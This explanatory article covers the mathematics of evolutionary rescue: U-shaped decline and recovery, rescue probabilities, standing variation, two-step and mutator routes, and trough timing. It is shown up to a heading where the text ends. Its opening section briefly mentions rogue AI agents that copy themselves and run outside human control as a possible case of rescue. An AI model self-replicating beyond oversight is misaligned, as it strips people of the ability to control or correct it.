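# The U-shaped population trajectory and the probability of evolutionary rescue

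## What is evolutionary rescue, and why is its curve U-shaped?

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population that would otherwise have died out survives by adapting. Conditions worsen, perhaps because of a poison, a drug or a new disease, and the population shrinks because its members no longer leave enough offspring to replace themselves. If a few members carry heritable traits that suit the new conditions, their descendants multiply while the rest dwindle. The total population falls to a low point and then rises again, which makes a U on a graph of population size against time. Conservation biologists hope for rescue in threatened species, while doctors and farmers try to prevent it in germs, tumours and pests. Writers on AI risk have asked whether rescue could also happen in rogue AI, meaning software agents that copy themselves and run outside human control.

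### The parts of the process

Every course of antibiotics is in effect a rescue experiment, as Bell (2017) points out in *Evolutionary Rescue*. Suppose that a patient with a bladder infection has 10,000 bacteria when they take the first pill, a starting size that biologists call N0. (A real infection has far more, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.) Nearly all the cells belong to the wild type, the original type, which maintained its numbers before treatment but cannot replace itself under the drug.

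Absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring, or copies, that an individual leaves. A type with an absolute fitness of 1 stays constant in number, and a type with a fitness below 1 declines. If wild-type cells leave an average of 0.99 descendants per generation under the drug, their number shrinks by 1% each generation, so the decline rate, r, is 0.01. Ecologists usually use r for the growth rate, but Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, used it for the decline rate so that it would be positive in a shrinking population. The theory is easier to follow if r always means decline.

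A rescue mutant is a variant whose absolute fitness under the stress is above 1. Its absolute fitness is (1 − r)(1 + s), where s is its advantage over the wild type, or roughly 1 + s − r when r and s are small. With r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the mutant grows by about 1% a generation. A variant with s between 0 and r also declines, but more slowly than the wild type.

That last point separates rescue from ordinary adaptation. Natural selection works on relative fitness, how well a type does compared with its neighbours, so a type can make up a growing share of a population even as its own numbers fall. Cells that leave 0.98 descendants on average will gradually replace those that leave 0.95. The population is then better adapted than before, but it still dies out, somewhat later than it would have. As Bell explains, the decline reverses only if at least one of the spreading types can more than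 replace itself.

Some rescue mutants may already be present when the stress begins, as standing variation at a frequency p0. Others arise afterwards by new mutation, with probability u per individual per generation. If u is one in 100,000, a population of 10,000 at first produces a new rescue mutant about once every ten generations, and less often as it shrinks.

Most of these mutants are lost by chance, because individuals of the same type vary randomly in how many offspring they leave, and a resistant cell can die before it divides. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, define this demographic stochasticity as randomness in births and deaths. It averages out in large groups but matters a great deal when a lineage consists of a single individual. The probability of establishment, meaning escape from early loss, is about 2(s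 − r) per copy, where s − r is the mutant's growth rate. A single mutant that grows by 1% a generation therefore has only about a 2% chance of establishment.

### Two curves added together

When one mutation is enough to save the population, the U is the sum of two curves, as Orr and Unckless (2014) show in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*. The wild type shrinks by a constant proportion each generation, following N0e^(−rt), where t counts generations. An established mutant lineage grows by a constant proportion, roughly as e^((s − r)t).

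The table below applies their approximate formula for new mutations to values they also simulated: N0 = 10,000, r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u = 1 in 100,000. The mutant numbers are averages over rescued populations only. The last column shows a population under the same stress but in which no rescue mutant ever appears.

| Generation | Wild type | Rescue mutants | Total, rescued population | Total, no mutant |
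|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3,679 | 68 | 3,747 | 3,679 |
| 200 | 1,353 | 185 | 1,538 | 1,353 |
| 300 | 498 | 502 | 1,000 | 498 |
| 400 | 183 | 1,365 | 1,548 | 183 |
| 500 | 67 | 3,710 | 3,777 | 67 |
| 600 | 25 | 10,086 | 10,111 | 25 |

The rescued population reaches its trough, the lowest point of the U, at about generation 300, with a tenth of its original numbers. This is the point where the mutants' gains begin to outweigh the wild type's losses, with each at about five individuals a generation. The mutants' growth rate doesn't change at the trough. They have grown at the same 1% a generation since they became established, and between generations 100 and 200 they nearly tripled while the total population fell by more than half.

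The rescued and doomed populations look almost identical for a long time. At generation 100, their totals differ by less than 2%, far too little to notice in a count that does not distinguish mutants from wild types. The doomed population then continues down the wild-type curve. The averages in the last column overstate its prospects, because a real population has a whole number of individuals and can reach zero while the average is still well above it. By a standard calculation for randomly reproducing lineages, half of such populations are extinct by roughly generation 570, when the average size is still about 35. Most populations are doomed with these values, since a new mutant establishes in only about 18 of 100.

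The exact shape depends on the genetics and on how quickly conditions worsen. On a logarithmic scale, where steady proportional change becomes a straight line, the single-mutation model produces a curve closer to a V, according to *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, a review of the theory by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues. When many genes of small effect contribute, the whole population adapts gradually and spends longer near its lowest size, so the bottom of the curve is rounder. The U shape arises when the stress is sudden. If conditions worsen slowly, a population that adapts fast enough can stay at a constant size throughout, and its survival still counts as rescue.

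Doctors have recorded both curves in patients. Uecker and colleagues cite 1970s data on tumours that shrank under treatment and then grew back, and 1990s measurements of HIV in which a drug-sensitive population fell while a resistant one rose. They find a similar pattern in the Covid-19 pandemic in Germany, where public-health measures were strong enough to reduce cases of the variant then in circulation but not of the more transmissible alpha variant, so total cases fell and then rose. Counting the two variants separately made it possible to predict the rebound before total cases began to rise.

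### When a rebound counts as rescue

A U-shaped curve on its own is weak evidence of evolutionary rescue, because populations recover for many reasons. A recovery is a rescue only if the spread of adapted types caused it. According to Uecker and colleagues, identifying a case requires documenting the evolutionary change and showing that the population would have gone extinct without it. Showing that it would have gone extinct is much harder than documenting the change.

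The bladder infection could fade and then return without evolutionary rescue. The patient may have stopped taking the pills, which eased the stress and let ordinary susceptible bacteria grow back. Or new bacteria may have arrived from elsewhere. Immigration can maintain a population indefinitely where it cannot sustain itself, so the test is whether the population would last if newcomers stopped arriving. The same difficulty affects some of the evidence on resistance. A survey of 24 large studies, quoted by Bell, found that antibiotic prescriptions were associated with resistant bacteria in the same patient for up to a year. Rescue would produce this association, but so would a fresh infection with a strain that was already resistant.

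Delayed effects of crowding can also produce a U-shaped curve that looks like evolutionary rescue. When animals outgrow their food supply, many starve, the food recovers while they are few, and their numbers rise again without genetic change. Parasites can cause a similar cycle by killing so many hosts that they can no longer spread easily, which lets the remaining hosts rebound. Another possible cause is plasticity, the capacity of individuals to adjust their bodies or behaviour to new conditions without any change in their genes. Chevin and Bridle note that a helpful plastic response can reduce the initial decline, so it may operate alongside evolution and be hard to separate from it.

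In a laboratory, researchers can run the comparison directly by stopping evolution in some of the populations. One method is to replace the individuals at every step with fresh ones from an unexposed stock, so that no adaptation accumulates. In the simplest models the comparison is trivial, since a population without the mutant always dies and every survivor therefore owes its survival to evolution. Where some populations would have survived anyway, the answer depends on the question. Uecker and colleagues give the example of 100 populations of which 90 survive when they can evolve and 60 when they cannot. Evolution then explains the survival of 30 in 100, and it saved three quarters of the 40 that would otherwise have died. If the survivors number 40 and 10 instead, evolution again explains 30 in 100, but it saved only a third of those otherwise doomed. (Both calculations assume that evolution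 never kills a population that would have lived.)

Biologists disagree about whether it is evolutionary rescue when a dose kills every susceptible cell at once and the population regrows from a handful of resistant cells that were already present. Bell classes this borderline case as competitive release, an ecological expansion by types whose competitors have gone, rather than as evolutionary change through natural selection. Uecker and colleagues count a very similar case as rescue. In an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943, bacteria grew freely before the researchers spread them on plates under a lethal stress, and the share of plates on which colonies appeared is, in effect, the probability of rescue. The causal test seems to support calling the borderline case rescue, because the population would die without the resistant cells, the resistance is heritable,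 and the population survives through the spread of the cells that carry it.

### How the idea took shape

The ideas behind evolutionary rescue are older than the term. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a favourable mutation in a stable population escapes early loss with a probability of only about 2s, which becomes 2(s − r) when the population is shrinking. In *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson described populations that become poorly adapted to their surroundings. Most die out, but a few reach a new way of life. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many deaths a population must suffer while one gene replaces another.

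For most of this period, though, theorists of adaptation treated population size as fixed. In a 1989 essay on the causes of extinction, John Maynard Smith described a threatened population as being in a race to adapt before it disappears, an image that later authors kept. The next year, the ecologist Robert Holt asked in print when natural selection slows extinction. Holt recalls, in the review by Uecker and colleagues, that he then suggested to the population geneticist Richard Gomulkiewicz that they work through the simplest case, one sudden change in a closed population, and treat extinction as inevitable below a critical population size. Their 1995 paper, *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, introduced the term "evolutionary rescue" and compared the time a population takes to fall to that critical size with the time it needs to adapt.

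Medical researchers had meanwhile developed much of the same theory under the names "resistance" and "escape". Uecker and colleagues trace the now standard form of the rescue probability to a little-cited 1966 article by Nissen-Meyer on antibiotic treatment, published almost thirty years before the term "evolutionary rescue" existed. Researchers in the two fields still rarely cited each other when Bell reviewed both literatures in 2017.

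Researchers in medicine and conservation have good reason to read each other's work, because they want opposite results from the same process. In Orr and Unckless's model, a population either adapts or goes extinct, so whatever makes one outcome less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. Doctors treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria with several drugs at once, partly because a germ is less likely to evolve resistance to all of them than to one. Conservationists want corals to adapt. The modelling studies of warming seas that Uecker and colleagues describe all predict that corals will die out if they cannot evolve greater heat tolerance, and that at least some reefs can persist if they can. Protecting only the coolest reefs as safe havens would neglect the warm ones, whose larvae may carry the heat tolerance that the cooler reefs will need.

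## How is the probability of rescue calculated?

A declining population produces a limited number of mutants before it goes extinct. In 2008, Orr and Unckless calculated the expected number of rescue mutants and the probability that each one founds a lasting lineage, then combined the two into the probability that at least one succeeds. Unlike Gomulkiewicz and Holt's 1995 model, their calculation needs no critical population size, because they count a population as extinct only when its last member dies.

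### How many mutants a doomed population produces

In the bladder infection example, N0 = 10,000, r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u = 1 in 100,000. There are 10,000 wild-type cells in the first generation, 9,900 in the second and 9,801 in the third. The series adds up to N0/r, so a million wild-type cells live in total during the decline. Each has a chance u of producing a rescue mutant, so the expected number of mutants is N0u/r, or 10.

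Waiting longer does not increase that total. In a stable population, a favourable mutation that dies out by chance will arise again, and eventually one will establish. But a declining population produces fewer new mutations as it shrinks, so Orr and Unckless describe their result as an upper limit on the chance that new mutations can save it.

The count depends on when mutations are assumed to happen. Orr and Unckless include mutants produced while the population is at its full starting size. Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, let mutations occur only as individuals reproduce under the stress, which multiplies the total by 1 − r. The two counts differ by 1% when r = 0.01 but tenfold when r = 0.9, so anyone who applies the formula to a very severe stress has to decide which version fits.

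### Why most mutants fail

Branching process theory gives the probability that one mutant establishes. It treats a lineage as a family tree whose members reproduce independently. Suppose that a rescue mutant leaves 1.01 offspring on average, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare, independent events do. About 36% of such mutants leave no offspring. Each offspring of the other mutants has the same 36% chance of leaving none. By the second generation 53% of the lineages have died out, and by the tenth 83% have. After that the losses slow, because the surviving lineages have grown. A lineage with 200 members disappears only if the descendants of all 200 die out, and the probability of that is less than 2%.

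The exact answer follows from one observation. A mutant's lineage lasts only if at least one of its offspring founds a lineage that lasts. Call the probability of lasting π and the mutant's absolute fitness m. A mutant then has mπ successful offspring on average, and under the Poisson distribution the chance that it has none is exp(−mπ), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Therefore

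π = 1 − exp(−mπ).

When the growth rate is small, expanding the right-hand side gives π ≈ 2(m − 1), which is 2(s − r). For a mutant that grows by 1% a generation, the approximation gives 2% and the full equation gives 1.97%.

The approximation 2(s − r) fails for mutations with large effects. For a mutant that grows by 50% a generation, it gives a 100% chance of establishing, whereas the full equation gives 58%. Orr and Unckless (2014) suggest using 1 − exp[−2(s − r)] in such cases, which gives 63%. They found that this makes the formulas more complicated but generally doesn't change the conclusions.

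The factor of 2 depends on how much luck affects reproduction. Uecker and colleagues note that if two mutants have the same growth rate, the one that reproduces and dies more slowly is more likely to establish, because its numbers fluctuate less. If cells divide and die at random at constant rates, the probability of establishment is the growth rate divided by the division rate. A mutant with a growth rate of 0.01 per day has a 10% chance of establishing if it divides 0.1 times a day, but only a 1% chance if it divides once a day.

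In a branching process, a successful lineage grows forever, which no real population does. Orr and Unckless argue that this rarely matters, because a lineage becomes practically safe from extinction at a size far below the limit that food or space imposes.

### The formula

If ten mutants each have a 2% chance of establishing, all ten fail with a probability of 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%. The population therefore has about an 18% chance of rescue. In general, all N0u/r mutants fail with a probability very close to exp[−2N0u(s − r)/r], and so

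P(new) = 1 − exp[−2N0u(s − r)/r].

The quantity in the brackets, without its minus sign, is the expected number of mutants that establish, which is 0.2 in this example. When this number is small, it nearly equals the probability of rescue, so doubling the population or the mutation rate nearly doubles the chance of survival. When it is large, further increases barely raise that chance. Uecker and colleagues write the general form as 1 − exp(−λp), where λ is the expected number of rescue mutants from all sources and p is the chance that each of them establishes.

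Some early models of drug resistance, including a 1979 cancer model by Goldie and Coldman, had the same exponential form but ignored the chance loss of mutants, in effect setting p to 1. With an average of ten mutants in the bladder infection, that would make resistance more than 99.99% likely instead of 18%.

Orr and Unckless calculated the probability for several sets of values, all with N0 = 10,000. The table gives their results for new mutations alone and for standing variants that were harmful or neutral before the stress.

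| Mutation rate u | s | r | New mutations | Formerly harmful variants | Formerly neutral variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11.3% |

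With u at 1 in a million and s = 0.03, doubling the decline rate r from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the chance of rescue by new mutation from 3.9% to 1.0%. The population shrinks twice as fast, so it produces half as many mutants, an average of 0.5 instead of 1. Each mutant also grows by only 1% a generation instead of 2%, so its chance of establishing falls from 4% to 2%. For a 50% chance of rescue, a population would need about 170,000 members at the lower decline rate and about 690,000 at the higher one.

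This double effect depends on holding s fixed, meaning that the extra stress harms the mutant as much as the wild type. If a resistant cell's growth rate does not fall as the drug dose rises, a faster decline reduces only the number of mutants. Which case applies depends on the particular stress and can't be determined from the formula.

Orr and Unckless checked the formula against simulations that followed every birth and death, with 10,000 runs for each set of values. The formula was accurate as long as s was modest. It extends easily to organisms that carry two copies of each gene, where 2N0 replaces N0 and s is the advantage of having one copy of the mutation. It also covers cases where any one of several genes could rescue the population. If ten equivalent genes each offered a 3.9% chance, the total chance of rescue would be about 33%. Orr and Unckless still concluded that new mutations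 in one or a few genes are unlikely to save a population unless it is very large or its decline is mild.

### Mutants that were there already

Rescue mutants that exist before the stress begins number N0p0, and each must also establish. By the same reasoning they rescue the population with probability 1 − exp[−2N0p0(s − r)]. Either source can be enough, so the probability of rescue from both together is

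P(total) = 1 − exp[−2N0(s − r)(p0 + u/r)].

If the bladder infection starts with five resistant cells, in addition to the ten expected to arise later, the chance of rescue rises from 18% to 26%.

Standing variation contributes more than new mutation when p0 is greater than u/r, a condition that Orr and Unckless published in 2014. The condition compares the number of mutants supplied by standing variation, N0p0, with the number supplied by new mutation, N0u/r. The population's size and the mutant's advantage don't affect the comparison, because they are the same for both sources. A faster decline favours standing variation because it slows the growth of both kinds of mutant but also shrinks the population that produces new ones. Orr and Unckless tested the condition with 100,000 simulated populations of 10,000, using values for which the two sources should contribute equally when there are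 three existing mutants, and the condition held up remarkably well.

The condition is harder to apply when p0 is unknown. A mutation that helps under the stress was often harmful before it, for example because resistance slows a cell's growth. New mutations then replace the ones that selection removes, and the mutant's average frequency settles at u divided by its fitness disadvantage before the stress. Substituting this average into the condition shows that standing variation matters more whenever that disadvantage was smaller than r.

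The table shows that the rule overstates the contribution of standing variation. Its formerly harmful variants had reduced fitness by 0.01. In the row with u at 1 in a million, s = 0.03 and r = 0.01, both sources supply an average of one mutant per population, yet new mutation rescues 3.9% of populations and standing variation only 2.2%. Standing variation rescues fewer because its mutants are unevenly spread. Most populations have none and a few have dozens, all descended from one or two earlier mutations, but a population with dozens still needs only one to succeed. In 2008, Orr and Unckless allowed for this variation and derived a stricter condition. For standing variation to contribute more at these values, its variants would have to have reduced fitness by less than about 0.003. If r is 0.02, standing variation does contribute more (1.4% against 1.0%), as expected with a faster decline.

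Variants that were neutral before the stress are much more likely to rescue a population, because selection did not keep them rare. In the same row, they rescue 10.5% of populations. The number of copies also varies widely between populations. Under the mutation rates that Orr and Unckless assumed, the average is about 100. A population needs about 3/[2(s − r)] copies, or 75 here, for a 95% chance of rescue, so 100 would be more than enough if every population had that many. Orr and Unckless leave open how often a previously neutral variant can be beneficial enough to reverse a decline.

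A population's history can matter as much as these long-run averages. Uecker and colleagues point out that most models assume mutation and selection are in balance before the stress, while many real populations have recently grown from a few founders. For example, a tumour in which many cells die has gone through more divisions to reach a given size than one in which few die, so it is more likely to contain resistant cells when treatment starts.

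### Different kinds of rescue mutant

The formula so far covers a single type of rescue mutant, with one value of s. Martin, Aguilée and colleagues (2013), in *The probability of evolutionary rescue*, extended it to mutations with varying effects, populations with overlapping generations, and the bottlenecks common in microbial populations. They showed that researchers can estimate a per capita rate of rescue (the expected number of established mutants divided by N0) from the fraction of populations that survive, without measuring u, s and p0 separately.

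With several types of mutation, each contributes in proportion to its mutation rate multiplied by its chance of establishing, so rare, strong mutations can contribute more than common, weak ones. If r is 0.01, a mutation with s = 0.05 contributes twice as much as one with s = 0.012 that occurs ten times as often, because the stronger mutant grows 20 times as fast. A harsher stress also reduces the number of types that can contribute to rescue, since a mutation that was just strong enough at one value of r may be too weak at a higher one. This is a third way that faster decline reduces rescue, which the single-type formula leaves out.

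Wahl and Campos studied populations in which only a limited set of mutations can arise. They used a model that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which fitness falls as an organism's traits get further from an ideal combination, and each mutation moves those traits a random step. In the usual version, every mutation is a new random step, so a population that produces enough mutants will eventually produce a good one. Wahl and Campos instead drew a fixed set of possible mutations for each population before the stress began. These could recur, but no others could arise.

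Limiting mutations to a finite set always lowered the probability of rescue, averaged over many sets, even though mutations were just as frequent and came from the same distribution. The loss was greatest for small sets and approached zero as the sets grew. It occurred because some sets contain no helpful mutation, and producing the same useless mutants again doesn't help the population. Wahl and Campos ran 1,000 simulations for each of 1,000 sets of ten mutations. The average probability of rescue was about 36%, but individual sets ranged from almost no chance to near certainty, and a substantial fraction rarely or never allowed rescue.

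In the single-type formula, a large enough population is almost sure to survive. But if half of all bacterial strains have no possible route to resistance, the average probability of rescue can't exceed one half, however large the population. Wahl and Campos found a similar upper limit as they raised the mutation rate. They expect the effect to be most important for organisms with small, tightly constrained genomes, such as viruses. The usual models would overestimate rescue in these organisms, so a treatment dose based on those models would be more cautious than necessary.

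### Rescue in two steps

A mutation that only slows a population's decline can still leave time for a second mutation that reverses it. Osmond, Otto and Martin derived approximate formulas for this kind of rescue in 2020 and found that, under some conditions, rescue is more likely to take two mutations than one. Stana, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) describe this result in *Evolutionary rescue by aneuploidy in tumors exposed to anticancer drugs* and note that Iwasa and colleagues had obtained essentially the same formulas for cancer years earlier.

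The calculation repeats the one-step argument, starting with the number of intermediate mutants that the wild type produces as it declines. Each mutant founds a lineage that will probably die out, but the full rescue mutation could arise whenever one of its members reproduces before then. The more slowly the intermediate type declines, the more chances there are for this mutation to arise.

Stana and colleagues applied this to aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes, which is widespread in tumours and can help cells to tolerate a drug. In their main example, based on melanoma, drug-sensitive cells divide at a rate of 0.1 per day and die at a rate of 0.14 per day. One division in 100 produces a helpful aneuploid cell, and one in 10 million produces a fully resistant mutant. If resistance had to arise directly, a tumour would need about 40 million cells before rescue became likely. With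 aneuploidy it would need about 4 million, a reduction of 89%.

Counting cell divisions gives the size of the reduction. Sensitive cells divide about 100 times for each aneuploid cell they produce, and that cell's descendants divide about 900 times on average before they die out. The resistance mutation therefore has about nine times as many opportunities to arise in aneuploid cells as in sensitive cells.

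Those 900 divisions depend on the assumption that aneuploid cells under the drug decline by only 0.01% a day. Stana and colleagues had no measurement of the division rate behind this figure, so they chose one. If the cells declined by 0.1% a day, their descendants would divide only about 90 times, and the advantage of the two-step route would nearly disappear. If their numbers held steady, the tumour would need only about 400,000 cells. The paper's rough estimates for three strains of breast cancer give little support to the two-step route. In one strain, the aneuploid cells can grow under the drug, so they rescue the tumour on their own. In the other two, they decline by about 2% to 3% a day, which is too fast by the paper's own criterion for them to be a useful intermediate step.

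Two-step rescue can also be very slow. In the melanoma example, small tumours that acquire resistance take an average of about 10,000 days, or 27 years, to produce the successful mutant. The model suggests that an intermediate type can matter if it barely declines. Stana and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how often real tumours meet that condition.

They also modeled a stress that itself produces mutants, assuming that the drug makes errors in dividing up the chromosomes ten times as common. About 0.14% of the cells would have the helpful aneuploidy before treatment, while new aneuploid cells arising during the decline would equal about 2.5% of the starting population. Comparing p0 with u/r suggests that new variation should dominate by a factor of about 18, and their more detailed calculation agrees. If the drug had no effect on chromosome errors, only a tenth as many new aneuploid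 cells would arise, and the two sources would be much closer in size.

### When the mutation rate can evolve

The mutation rate is a trait that can change. Mutators are lineages with an unusually high mutation rate, often because they have lost a gene that corrects copying errors in DNA. Some mutators of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* have rates up to 1,000 times those of typical laboratory strains.

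If mutators make up a fraction α of a population and mutate F times as fast as the rest, the average mutation rate rises by a factor of 1 + (F − 1)α. Tuffaha and Wahl (2025) show in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* that when the probability of rescue is low and mutation does little harm, mutators raise that probability by the same factor. A population in which 5% of members mutate five times as fast would be 20% more likely to survive, so a 1% chance would become 1.2%.

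Mutators that arise only after the simulation begins help less reliably. Rescue through them also takes two steps, with one mutation raising the mutation rate and another rescuing the population. When the wild type rarely mutates, such mutators are likely to take over only if conditions worsen very slowly. In the cases that Tuffaha and Wahl examined, allowing mutators to emerge raised the overall probability of rescue by up to 40%.

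Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a high mutation rate slows growth. Tuffaha and Wahl assume that growth falls steadily as the mutation rate rises, reaching zero at an average of one mutation per genome per generation. Strong mutators are therefore most useful in populations that otherwise mutate slowly. If the wild type already mutates quickly, a further increase can do more harm than good, and can even leave mutators unable to reproduce. The exact wild-type rate above which mutators do more harm than good depends on how steeply growth is assumed to fall and on the population limit of 10,000, which is small for microbes.

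In the simulations, mutators did not take over any population under constant conditions, but they took over some under stress, because a rescue mutation that arises in a mutator carries the high mutation rate with it as it spreads. A population can therefore come out of one crisis better able to produce mutants in the next, although harmful mutations will tend to bring the rate down again if conditions stay stable.

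### Changing stress, competition and cooperation

Orr and Unckless assume that the stress arrives all at once and then stays the same. When the stress changes over time, so do the supply of mutants and their chance of establishing. Uecker and colleagues describe the standard method for this case, which is to multiply the size of the wild-type population, its mutation rate and the establishment probability at each moment, and add up the results over the whole decline. The total replaces the exponent in the original formula. In Tuffaha and Wahl's model, for example, a mutant's prospects depend on when it arises, because the rescue mutation is a disadvantage at first and becomes useful only as conditions worsen. Mutants that appear too early tend to die out.

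The probability of rescue is also harder to calculate when stress fluctuates, because a population that gets occasional relief may not be certain to go extinct without a mutant. The model in *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment* covers regular and irregular changes, and it requires a separate calculation of how long the wild type would last. Uecker and colleagues find that most recent rescue models of drug resistance still leave out changes in drug concentration, even though the concentration in a patient's body rises and falls with every dose.

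Competition usually lowers the chance of rescue. The basic model leaves it out, so mutants grow at full speed even while the population is large. Orr and Unckless simulated two alternatives, one in which crowding reduced the fitness of both types and one in which it reduced only the mutants' fitness. Rescue was less likely in both, because most mutants arise early, when crowding slows their growth and they are most likely to die out by chance. Ignoring competition may cause little error if the population falls quickly. Stana and colleagues added competition for resources to their tumour model and found that the simpler formulas still matched the simulations for biologically realistic values. They had expected this because the drug soon thins out the cells.

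The most basic assumption is that each mutant's fate is independent of every other's. Competition makes this less accurate, and so does cooperation, as when resistant bacteria break down an antibiotic and protect their neighbours. Uecker and colleagues say that calculating the chance of establishment for mutants that help one another will require new mathematics. In some species, individuals also need others around to find mates or food, so a population that would grow at a moderate size shrinks if it falls below a critical size. The formula would overstate such a species' chance of rescue, because it uses the same mutant growth rate for a population of ten as for one of ten thousand.

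## How low does a rescued population fall, and when does it turn?

In the bladder infection example, populations rescued by new mutation fall to an average of a tenth of their starting size before recovering. If the mutants are present from the start, the population falls less and starts growing again sooner. In 2014, Orr and Unckless derived a population curve for each case and used it to calculate when the average population starts growing again and how many individuals remain at that point.

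### The average curve

If a few copies of the rescue mutant exist when the stress begins, the average size of a rescued population after t generations is

N(t) = N0e^(−rt) + e^((s − r)t)/[2(s − r)].

The first term is the declining wild type and the second is the mutants. If the mutant arises during the decline instead, the second term is smaller by a factor of r/s:

N(t) = N0e^(−rt) + (r/s)e^((s − r)t)/[2(s − r)].

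With r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the mutant term in the first equation gives 50 mutants at generation 0, even if the population had only one. This apparent error is due to an effect that Orr and Unckless call oversampling, which they took from a 1971 argument by John Maynard Smith.

Suppose that 1,000 populations each start with a single mutant. At 1% growth a generation, the average number of mutants per population is about 14 after 265 generations, or 14,000 in all. But about 980 of the lineages have died out by then, so the other 20 populations have all the mutants, about 700 each. A lineage that starts from one copy and survives is therefore as large, on average, as one that grew smoothly from 50 copies.

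Survivors reach this size through early luck. Most small lineages die out, so those that last tend to be the ones that happened to multiply quickly at first. Azevedo and Olofsson (2021) derived an exact version of the curve that includes this early phase in *A branching process model of evolutionary rescue*. By their formula, a lineage that will eventually establish averages about 11 members after ten generations and 53 after 50. Steady growth of 1% per generation would have produced 1.1 and 1.6. Once the lineage is large, luck averages out and it grows at the ordinary rate.

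If we ignore this effect and assume that a single mutant grows smoothly from one copy, the predicted trough comes at about generation 460, with 200 individuals left. The corrected equation predicts a trough at generation 265, with about 1,400 left. Orr and Unckless simulated this case 100,000 times, and the average closely followed the corrected curve.

The number of mutants at the start hardly affects a rescued population's curve, as long as that number is small. Starting with ten copies instead of one makes rescue about nine times as likely, but when rescue happens, usually only one of the ten founds a lasting lineage, so the curve is much the same.

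The factor r/s in the second equation reflects the delay before the successful mutation arises. In populations that survive, this delay averages about 1/r generations, or 100 here. Each generation of delay leaves about 1% fewer mutants at any later date. Averaging the remaining fraction over all possible delays gives r/s, or one half, so the average number of mutants is later the same as if 25 copies had been present from the start.

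### The time and depth of the trough

At the trough, the mutants' gains equal the wild type's losses, so (s − r) × mutants = r × wild type, which gives

mutants / wild type = r/(s − r).

This ratio grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation, so the time of the trough is the time the ratio takes to reach its target. In the example with existing mutants, the ratio starts at an effective 50 to 10,000 and has to reach 1 to 1. That is a 200-fold increase, which takes about 265 generations at 2% a generation. New mutants start from an effective 25 and need a 400-fold increase, which takes 300 generations. In general, the trough comes at

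t = ln(2N0r)/s for standing variation, and t = ln(2N0s)/s for new mutation,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting the first of these times back into its curve gives the average size at the trough:

N(min) = [N0s/(s − r)] × (2N0r)^(−r/s).

For new mutation, 2N0s replaces 2N0r. The table gives the results for N0 = 10,000 and s = 0.02 at three decline rates.

| Decline rate r | Mutants' share at the trough | Trough, standing variation | Trough, new mutation |
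|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25% | 4,216 at generation 230 | 2,981 at generation 300 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1,414 at generation 265 | 1,000 at generation 300 |
| 0.015 | 75% | 555 at generation 285 | 447 at generation 300 |

When rescue depends on new mutations, the rate of decline strongly affects how low the population falls but not when it turns. Orr and Unckless explain that two effects on the timing cancel. A faster decline slows the mutants' growth, which delays the turn. But it also means that a successful mutant must have arisen early, before the wild type became too rare to produce one, which makes the turn come sooner. When the mutants are already present, there is no wait for a mutation to arise, so a faster decline only delays the turn.

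The timing of the trough depends most on the mutant's advantage, s. For rescue by new mutation, doubling s to 0.04 while keeping r at 0.01 moves the trough from generation 300 to about generation 167. Doubling the starting population instead delays it by only 35 generations.

A larger population keeps more individuals at its trough but a smaller share of its starting number. With r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, a population of 100,000 saved by one new mutant falls to about 3,200, or 3% of its starting size, compared with 10% for a population of 10,000. The share is smaller because the mutant lineage is no larger than in the smaller population but has ten times as many wild types to replace.

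At the trough, mutants make up a fraction r/s of the population. Orr and Unckless checked the corresponding ratio of mutants to wild types in simulations with s = 0.02. For r = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, the predicted ratios are 0.053, 0.333 and 1.00, and the simulations gave 0.054, 0.316 and 0.923. In the mildest of these declines, mutants make up only about 5% of the population when its numbers begin to rise, so a small genetic sample taken then could easily miss the cause of the recovery. When r is close to s, the wild type has almost disappeared before the population starts to grow.

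The population returns to its starting size at about generation 530 with standing variation and about generation 600 with new mutation. Orr and Unckless call these estimates crude because the mutants' growth may slow before they reach the old population size, and the new environment may support fewer individuals than the old one.

### How much single populations differ

Individual populations need not follow the average curve. Orr and Unckless note that the lowest point of the average curve need not equal the average of the individual populations' lowest points. The average of the individual lowest points can't be higher than the lowest point of the average curve, because when that curve reaches its trough at generation 300, every population is at or above its own minimum. Most are above it because they have already begun to recover or have further to fall.

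The size of the gap depends on how much the mutant lineages vary in size. Orr and Unckless use an exponential distribution for the size of a lineage that has escaped early loss, so the standard deviation equals the mean. About 63% of such lineages are smaller than average, and one in ten is about a tenth of the average size or less. A small lineage takes longer to offset the wild type's losses, so the population starts to recover later and from a lower point.

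For the example with existing mutants, this distribution implies that individual minima average about 1,250 and come at about generation 294, compared with 1,414 at generation 265 for the average curve. Four in five populations have a minimum between about 460 and 2,150. With new mutation, the waiting time is also uncertain. Individual minima average about 840, at about generation 344, and four in five fall between roughly 220 and 1,600. Their turning points range from about generation 250 to 450.

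Like Orr and Unckless's estimate of the spread, these estimates assume that the wild type shrinks smoothly. But by generation 300 the number of wild-type individuals averages about 500 with a standard deviation of more than 200, so the true minima are more scattered and somewhat lower on average.

The average trough is a poor guide to whether a particular population will go extinct, because about a third of the populations rescued by new mutations fall below 500, half the average, before they recover.

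### When many mutants succeed

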